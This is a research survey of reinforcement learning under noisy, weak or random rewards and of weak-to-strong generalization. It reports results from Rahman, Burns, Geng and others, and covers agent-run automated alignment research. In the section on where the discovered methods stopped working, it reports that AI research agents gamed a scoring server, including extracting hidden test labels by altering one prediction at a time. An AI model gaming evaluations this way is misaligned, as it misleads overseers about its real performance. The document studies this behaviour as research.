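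Verifiers also rejected correct solutions, mostly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi give the study's rejection rates as 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare the solution with it, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved this mistake. These errors matter because correct solutions to hard problems are rare, and if the verifier rejects the only one in a group, the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO.

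Making the verifier more capable had limited benefit. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy here is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict had the same problem.

However, this study compared different models at one point in time, whereas the worry is about a single model that improves during training. Gupta and Joshi treat the decline as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key. They mention one case from RL, in which a reward model for individual reasoning steps lost accuracy as training went on. This resembles the known problem of reward over-optimization, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward model.

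### How much of the gain survives

Those who think a little supervision is enough can reply that most of the improvement remains even with very poor labels. In an earlier experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 29.1 points. A loss of 9 points would leave more than two thirds of that gain. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found even greater tolerance of random errors. With 40% of the rewards flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the rewards were correct.

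Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between Lv and colleagues' result and Zhu and Kang's to the type of error. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are unrealistic because a typical verifier is a fixed program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

Most of the surviving two thirds was also probably not learned from the labels, since the format-only reward did at least as well without any. A better argument for tolerance is that answer keys are rarely entirely wrong, and with 10% wrong labels the loss was only 1.5 points.

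The other reply is that the models were small, and larger ones may depend less on their labels. This is a fair objection to the mathematics experiments, which used models of at most 7 billion parameters, but not to the text-to-SQL runs, where much larger models still lost 5.7 to 12.1 points. However, 62% of the examples in those runs had needed correcting, so the runs don't show how much a large model would lose if most of its labels were correct.

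## The case that the pretrained model decides

On the third view, how good feedback must be depends mainly on what a model had learned before RL began. Arguments about feedback quality often assume one answer for every model.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen. A model solves a problem in several steps, is rewarded only for the final answer, and sometimes reaches the right answer by a flawed shortcut. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortcut gives the right answer 20% of the time. A correct first step leads to a reward only if the model also gets the later steps right. If it does so 60% of the time, the correct step is rewarded more often than the shortcut, so RL makes the correct step more common. If it does so only 10% of the time, RL strengthens the shortcut instead, even though the verifier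 is equally accurate in both cases.

### How quickly the training reward levels off

Rahman and colleagues ran the broadest experiment on this question. They compared instruction-tuned Llama models with Qwen2.5 models, some of which had an extra trillion tokens of mathematical pretraining. They tested the models on mathematics, science and program-generated graph puzzles, expecting pretraining to have covered the first well, the second moderately and the third hardly at all. For each combination of model and subject, they tried small training sets, wrong labels and rewards that the model generated itself.

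Their main measurement is the saturation step, the point in training at which the model has almost stopped earning more reward:

saturation step = first update at which average training reward ≥ 0.99 × its maximum over the run

These are the results of training on eight mathematics problems for 496 updates, with gains in percentage points up to the saturation step:

| Model | Saturation step | MATH500 | AMC | SCP-Hard (science) |
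|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +18.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +12.7 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +3.9 |

Llama mastered its eight problems much faster than the Qwen models, but improved less on new ones. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. While the reward is still climbing, a model is learning something it can use on other problems, and once the reward saturates, there is little left to learn from the same problems. In mathematics, the Qwen models did about as well with 8 problems as with 2,048, whereas Llama needed at least 512 for meaningful improvement.

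However, the saturation step is only a rough guide to the size of the gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated earlier than the math version of the model but gained more on MATH500 (42.6 points, according to another table in the same paper). In the graph puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B saturated at step 29 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at step 150. Llama still gained slightly more on one of the two puzzle types (10.1 points versus 8.3), while Qwen gained far more on the other (19.8 versus 1.8).

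The comparison also favours Qwen because the Llama models had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen models had not. The Qwen models therefore had more to gain from just learning to present an answer, which accounted for much of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' single-problem runs.

### Wrong labels and self-generated rewards

To test the effect of noisy labels, Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 answers to a problem and replaced the correct label with the model's most common wrong answer, which the model could easily learn to repeat. They corrupted up to 90% of the labels in most settings.

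With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models scored close to what they reached with clean labels. Above that, the results diverged:

| Model and subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen on mathematics and science | Still improved with 70% wrong labels |
| Qwen on graph puzzles | Deteriorated from 50% |
| Llama on mathematics and science | Deteriorated from 50% |

Qwen's decline on graph puzzles is the most informative result here, because it shows that a model family's tolerance of noise can vary. Llama apparently learned wrong answers in mathematics as readily as right ones, since its training reward was nearly the same however many labels were wrong.

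These results look more favorable than those of Zhu and Kang, who found no harmless level of noise for a Qwen model in mathematics. Both findings can hold, because a model can keep improving with 70% wrong labels and still end up worse than it would have with correct ones. Rahman and colleagues also used an automatic checker to identify wrong answers, so some of their "wrong" labels may have been correct. In the set that Zhu and Kang cleaned, 16.4% of the "wrong" labels were correct.

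Rewards without any answer key were much less reliable. Training on self-certainty, which is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens, eventually ruined performance in every setting. Majority vote, which rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, improved only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models, although Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while before collapsing after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering "0" to unrelated questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, which earned full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar split between model families. Llama3.1-8B got worse from the start under every self-generated reward, while Qwen models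 improved before they declined.

### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

Rahman and colleagues tested whether models saturate early because they try too few approaches. They had GPT-4o group each model's solutions by strategy. Llama's solutions to the mathematics training problems were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety could not explain Llama's weaker results.

They then had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They call this property faithfulness. An unfaithful solution might work out 12 and then state 15 because the verifier has rewarded 15 before. Learning to write "15" after any working doesn't help a model solve the next problem. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers were faithful much less often than Qwen's.

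The diagnosis fits mathematics best. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers were faithful, and in the graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar rates of faithful answers. Only a combined measure, the variety of strategies among faithful solutions, distinguished the better model in all three subjects. That measure is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after variety alone had ranked the models wrongly. It also rests on samples of 16 answers to each of eight problems at selected points in training, and on the judgement of a language model, o3. When the researchers compared o3 with two other judges on a small sample, agreement was substantial but far from perfect (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement, was 0.75 and 0.65).

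Another difficulty is that Rahman and colleagues call faithfulness a property that a model has before RL, but they tracked it during RL, when rapid memorisation could itself be causing unfaithful answers. To find out whether faithfulness mattered, they had to change the model before RL.

### Repairing Llama

Rahman and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B without instruction tuning. They pretrained one copy further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned both on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, with SFT data that contained either long written reasoning ending in a correct answer or only the final solution. Finally, they ran RL on mathematics with each of the three kinds of poor supervision.

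| Preparation | 8 problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned Llama | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| SFT on solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| SFT on written reasoning | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining + SFT on solutions only | No gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Extra pretraining + SFT on written reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

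The ordinary Llama's failure with eight problems is odd, because the same model gained 10.8 points on MATH500 in the earlier experiment. The later runs allowed much longer answers, which may have affected the result.

SFT on written reasoning made the model's answers more faithful and delayed saturation, as the diagnosis predicts. The extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens helped little without it, so exposure to mathematics alone was not enough. But no run used the extra pretraining without any SFT, and the full repair was tried on only one small model in one subject.

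This is the best evidence that a model's preparation causes the difference, since all the prepared copies shared the same architecture and original pretraining. It also qualifies the claim that pretraining decides the outcome, because most of the repair depended on SFT, which is post-training. The SFT used 43,500 worked solutions with checked answers, so its supervision was detailed and mostly accurate. Eight problems or a bad answer key were then enough for the rest of the repair.

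### Matching the model to the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that whether coarse or noisy supervision is enough depends on how well the model matches the task, which they call model–task alignment and measure by pass@k before training. If a model can find the right answer within several attempts, a little feedback may be enough to make it find that answer reliably. If it almost never finds the right answer, it has much more to learn from RL.

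They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic, training each on a single example and on a full dataset with correct rewards. The logic tests included SynLogic, a collection of synthetic puzzles, and Operation, a section of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench. For the single example, this table uses the one that Wang and colleagues' selection method picked:

| Model and test | Match | Untrained | One example | Full dataset |
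|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | Strong | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, MATH500 | Weak | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

The SynLogic results count against the strongest version of this view. Qwen had almost no success at first, but training on the full dataset with accurate rewards raised it to 42.6%. Training still worked despite the weak starting model, which made the quality and quantity of the supervision matter more.

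A rival explanation for Qwen's success is that its pretraining data included the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 21.2% of them word for word, which suggests it had seen them. But it completed none of the Operation problems, and one example still helped there. Memorisation may therefore explain part of the mathematics result, but not the whole pattern.

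Single-example training failed on logic partly because Qwen failed every initial attempt at the selected puzzle, which left it nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two more puzzles, which Qwen initially solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. Both models soon mastered them and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. One example could therefore teach a model something about an unfamiliar task, though much less than the mathematics results suggest.

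### Changing what goes into pretraining

Comparisons between Qwen and Llama leave many differences uncontrolled. Following one model through pretraining is a cleaner approach. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 154 saved versions (checkpoints) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A smaller model, such as Pythia-1B, labelled responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers used those labels to train a linear classifier on each frozen checkpoint's internal representations.

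Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not surpass the teacher. With later checkpoints, student performance rose past the teacher's and eventually fluctuated without further improvement. The same labels could therefore produce a student worse or better than the teacher, depending on how far pretraining had gone.

The result is less surprising than it may sound, because a 6.9-billion-parameter network near the start of pretraining is large but not yet capable enough to be a strong student. In Yao and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, a student that starts from random parameters fails even with correct labels, but one that starts close enough to the right solution can surpass a biased teacher. In simulations, a starting correlation of 0.1 with the right solution was too low, while 0.7 or more was enough.

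Other experiments changed the content of pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting, but any problems they saw in a second setting were the shortest kind, with two operations. All the models then received the same RL in both settings. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not carry the skill over to it. When it made up 1%, RL worked there even on problems with 20 operations.

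Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that relevant training text also mattered more than model size for how much RL helped. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried RL at different points during pretraining. On the harder MATH problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text made RL considerably more effective. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before RL but did not increase the gain from RL.

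Both studies used accurate rewards, so they show that pretraining limits what RL can do, but not how much errors in the feedback would limit it further. Bansal and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on the random seed as well as the starting checkpoint. With only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, but between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with some seeds did not improve at all.

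### Prediction or hindsight

The view would explain very little if "poorly prepared" only meant "failed to learn". To be useful, it has to predict failures before training starts.

The saturation step cannot do this, because its definition uses the highest reward in the whole run. Still, Llama's reward levelled off at step 55 of 496, so a developer watching the curve could have suspected a problem after about a ninth of the run. Rahman and colleagues recommend looking for a reward that has levelled off while test scores stay flat. More RL is then unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to improve the starting model.

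Pass@k can be measured before RL, and several studies support using it to predict performance afterwards. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) used a stricter test, fitting a line to half of a set of fine-tuned models and using it to predict how the other half would perform after RL. Pass@64 and the loss on unseen examples predicted the models' ranking better than single-attempt accuracy did. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) reports that a predictor using only measurements of models before RL came within about one percentage point of one fitted to seven RL-trained models.

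However, a model's final score can be forecast well without knowing how much noise the model can tolerate. Wu and colleagues come closer to forecasting that tolerance, since they measured pass@k before trying several kinds of poor supervision. Most results fit their categories, with some exceptions. For example, they classed Qwen as well matched to Counterfactual, another section of KOR-Bench, but training on majority votes lowered its score from 17.2% to 16.3%. They also set no threshold for a strong match, which leaves borderline cases open to judgement.

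He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, propose a short trial run to predict how much a model will gain from RL. They train the model on its own majority votes and count the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary RL with correct answers. The trial predicted these gains better than pass@k did and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Three models fell below 1% by step 22 and the other four lasted at least 112 steps, so the trial clearly separated two groups but gives less evidence about the order within them. The training needs no answer key, but checking whether the rewards are accurate would seem to require one, although He and colleagues say the trial needs none.

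A convincing test would state in advance which models should fail under a given kind of poor supervision, and then train them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, came close to this with a small Transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. Ding used measurements taken before training to forecast which runs would collapse when the network learned from its own majority votes. The forecasts ranked the runs usefully by risk, but they underestimated how often collapse would happen and were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse. One reason was that the forecasts included a protective effect that training then weakened.

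## How far a strong model can surpass the labels it learns from

If post-training mostly selects among abilities that a model already has, a strong model should be able to learn from a weaker teacher and still surpass it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in December 2023 with a future problem in mind. Human ratings work well for steering a model as long as people can tell good output from bad. But if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, reviewers may be unable to tell whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run. No such model existed in 2023, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

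### The 2023 experiments

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. Small models served as teachers and larger ones as students.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The first consisted of 22 language datasets, on subjects such as sentiment and ethics, which the team turned into questions with two possible answers. The second was finding the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which of several ChatGPT responses a person would prefer, which is what reward models are trained to do.

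| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | PGR as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to more than 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Roughly constant |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but only the language results fit the prediction that label quality matters less as models get stronger. The abilities needed for the language tasks were also the easiest to elicit. On many of the seven language datasets checked, giving the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

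The reward-modelling result is the most worrying of the three because that setting is closest to how developers use human judgement in practice. With a PGR of 0.1, if a teacher predicted 60% of preferences correctly and the fully supervised student 70%, the weakly supervised student would reach only 61%. Choosing a teacher closer in size to the student did not help much. The team measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences. Training another model to maximise their scores could have exposed further errors.

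### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from the teacher's label, even when the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a "confidence loss", a second term in the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the label. Suppose the student gives "true" a probability of 90% and the teacher's label is "false". The extra term pushes that probability towards 100%, counteracting the label's effect of lowering it.

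With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly reduced the performance of smaller students, which makes sense, since a student's confidence is useful only if its own prediction is better than the label.

Chess and reward modelling needed other methods. In chess, it helped to use a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling examples for the next. The same chain did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Adding early stopping, which ends training before the student has fully fitted the labels, brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, the team used correct labels to choose the stopping point, which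 a developer with only weak labels could not do.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

One reason is that the student may be unable to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. If a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes scattered mistakes, a larger model can easily learn the general rule from those labels but may find no pattern in the mistakes. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to memorise them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that a limited number of labels can have a similar effect, because it keeps the student from reproducing its teacher exactly.

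A teacher's accuracy only partly indicates how useful it is. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors.

Another reason is that pretraining may already have made the right distinction prominent inside the student, so the labels only need to identify it. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the strong model's internal representations, using correct labels. It averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks. Fine-tuning the strong model on weak labels first, despite their errors, made the correct answers easier to read from its representations, and the same kind of classifier then reached 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached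 82%.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that weak labels can bring out one pretrained feature of a simplified two-layer network and leave the others largely intact. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed the search for that feature, which fits the earlier finding that weak labels help only after enough pretraining.

The training objective works against both of these because it rewards the student for copying the teacher. With unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning should produce a perfect copy and a PGR of 0. In many cases, the OpenAI students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student must be repeating the teacher's mistakes on at least 15% of questions.

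When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.15. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same pattern in small networks with plentiful data. The student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but with too much training its error rose back to nearly the teacher's level.

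### A limit on the improvement

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how much early stopping can achieve in a simple kind of network. Teacher and student differ only in width, and the student is infinitely wide. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The best possible result is then

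student error ≥ (teacher error)²

A teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01, and a teacher with an error of 0.5 could produce one with an error of 0.25. With correct labels, this student could eventually reduce its error to zero, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is at most 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A worse teacher therefore raises the lowest error the student can reach and reduces the share of the gap it can close.

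The student can improve on its teacher because it learns broad patterns in the labels before fine detail. When the truth is a broad pattern and the teacher's mistakes are mostly fine detail, training can stop after the student has learned the pattern but before it has learned much of the detail. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with exactly its teacher's error. When the truth contains both broad and fine patterns, the best possible result may be out of reach because the two kinds of pattern need different stopping times.

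The derivation relies on approximations that closely match the simulations. It matters more that this student, unlike a pretrained language model, starts with no knowledge. The formula describes only the effect of early stopping, and a pretrained student could do better.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

A weak model's answers can also be useful when copying them would harm a student model. Geng, Ivison and colleagues showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) by pairing each answer from a weak model with one from an even weaker model and training the student to prefer the weak model's answer. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

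A toy experiment shows how learning from preference pairs differs from imitation. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its responses. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, making almost every word a heading. The model had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but the pairs didn't indicate an upper limit.

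In the main experiment, the student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks. The researchers treated the larger of two models as the better one, so nobody had to judge individual answers.

| Source of chosen and rejected answers | Average of chosen model | Average of rejected model | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
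| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | – | – | 63.0 |

The original data came from much larger models, and GPT-4o judged it at a cost of about $10,000. The cheap pairs did equally well, even though they were noisy. GPT-4o agreed only 80.5% of the time with the rule that the larger model's answer is better.

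But the averages overstate how weak the teachers were. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the student started at 31.2, so some of the student's rise to 42.6 may have come from a teacher that was better at math. GSM8K is a fairer test because the student started ahead, at 76.0 to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's 66.2. Training the student to prefer that model's answers over a smaller Qwen model's still raised its score to 79.8.

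In the best-controlled comparison, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, so no preferred answer was better than what the model could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2 and supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The direction of the preference mattered, but the gain was small.

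For the method to work well, the two answers must differ enough in quality. GPT-4o rated answers on a five-point scale, and the gains grew until the average difference reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The chosen answers must also not be much worse than the student's own, which probably explains why the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model helped less than the quality difference would predict. Even then, preferring a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that training lowered the probability of both answers, even though both were better than the student's own.

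They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. The difference between the two teachers points towards the truth, because the better teacher is closer to it, but it also contains their errors. The student improves if the useful part outweighs the errors that reinforce its own. For example, if the problem has more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% will improve a student that is 80% accurate. This result depends on the teachers being random, because their errors then rarely line up with the student's. Real language models often share training data and make similar mistakes, so a student may gain less from them.

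### Automated researchers take up the problem

By 2026, AI agents could search for weak-to-strong methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic with nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy started from a different broad suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was choosing the better of two chat responses, much like the reward-modelling task on which the OpenAI students had done poorly.

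Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

One of the methods they found, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when to believe the teacher:

1. Show the untrained strong model each pair of responses, using several prompts and both orders, and record how strongly it favours one response.
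2. Note how confident the teacher is, how stable the strong model's preference is, and whether the two agree.
3. Use these measurements to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example. This step uses no correct labels. It looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference to get a new probability that each response is the better one.
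5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and update the probabilities. Do this twice.

For example, in step 4, suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the weight for A is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so A still has a 73% chance. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 31%. Like the confidence loss, this step lets a strong model overrule its teacher, but it also accounts for how reliable the teacher seems on each example.

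A much simpler method reached 0.68. It trained first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller updates. The success of such a simple method suggests that the human baseline left a lot of room for improvement.

### Where the discovered methods stopped working

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR computed from the correct labels. The student never trained on those labels, but the scores influenced which methods the agents kept. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers normally use to tune a method before testing it. The 0.97 therefore probably somewhat overestimates how well the method would do on new data.

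A fairer test applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers adjusted settings but left the methods unchanged. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate on code.

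Wen and colleagues also tried the five-step method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The model improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Its initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects it elicited these preferences badly, since it asked only for a one-letter choice and did not let the model reason first. The team did not test the best method at this scale, so the trial is weak evidence about that method.

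The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right. In code, they grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Some agents ran the code against tests they had written, and others discovered individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But none of them had predicted the tricks, and some of the dataset shortcuts also worked on the harder problems meant to test generalization.

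A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used newer agents to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and measured the results on benchmarks for those faults. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer than the Sonnet 4 trial provided, although researchers already knew how to measure these faults.

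### What PGR can show without an answer key

Computing PGR requires correct labels both to train the fully supervised student and to score all three models. A developer who had to rely on weak supervision would not have these labels. PGR can therefore show that a method works on tasks with known answers, but the developer must still judge whether it will work on a task without them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this point about safety research in general in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*: where nobody can evaluate performance directly, researchers have to predict how training will generalize. The drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code shows how hard such predictions can be, even between two tasks with answer keys.

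The disagreement between student and teacher can be measured without correct labels, but it does not always show whether the student has improved on the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Li and Cai show that this can fail when the student cannot fully represent the truth. They construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, teacher labels and student predictions, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. In one, the student does worse than the teacher, with a squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. In the other, it does better, with 8.25 against 11.25.

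A high PGR also doesn't show that the weak labels brought out a latent ability. The shortcut of choosing the most common answer used no teacher and none of the student's knowledge of mathematics. Because PGR is an average, a student with a score of 0.97 could still make most of its remaining mistakes on the cases where errors do the most harm.

Small models may also be misleading substitutes for people. Burns and colleagues note that strong models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. Their students had also probably seen text resembling the test tasks during pretraining, whereas a superhuman skill might not appear in any human text and could be harder to elicit. They tested part of this second concern with image models, and a student pretrained without classification labels still did significantly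 better than its weak teacher. This result is encouraging, but image classification is not a superhuman skill.

A small number of correct labels can settle much of the uncertainty about whether weak supervision has helped. In Li and Cai's mathematical setting, the number needed depends on how close the decision is and how much uncertainty remains after using the unlabelled data, and it does not grow with the size of the student's representation. Checking a sample is therefore practical even when expert judgments are very expensive, but only if experts are able to judge at least a few cases.

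## Why random and wrong rewards can raise test scores

A weak teacher's labels are usually right more often than chance. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took away even that. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, gave each answer a reward with a probability of 50%, and still saw its score on MATH500 rise by 21.4 points. They also tried four other rules for giving rewards, keeping everything else the same:

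| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, from 49.4% |
|---|---|
| Those that matched the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Those that matched a wrong answer the model often gave | +24.1 |
| A random half | +21.4 |
| Any with a final answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Zhu and Kang found that some of the "wrong" labels were correct, which helps explain why training on them can raise test scores. The gains from random rewards are harder to explain.

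The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. OLMo models' scores changed little under the random, wrong-answer and format-only rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse.

### Why the coin toss can't be the teacher

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other answers in its group. Suppose three of four answers are correct and coin tosses reward two of the four. The rewarded answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Over many tosses, each answer, correct or not, is rewarded and penalised equally often, so its average advantage is zero. Random rewards therefore can't be working simply because most of the model's answers are correct.

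Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. No step of training with random rewards depends on which answers are correct, so changing the definition of a correct answer would not change the probability of producing any given model. The gain in test scores must therefore come from the update rule, the model, its prompts or how the test measures performance.

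### A habit worth strengthening

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote the expected output itself. Even so, it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, that shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4% without any training.

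Strengthening the habit of answering with code would hurt other models. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned OLMo model, used code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Code also explains only part of Qwen's gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format-only reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH500.

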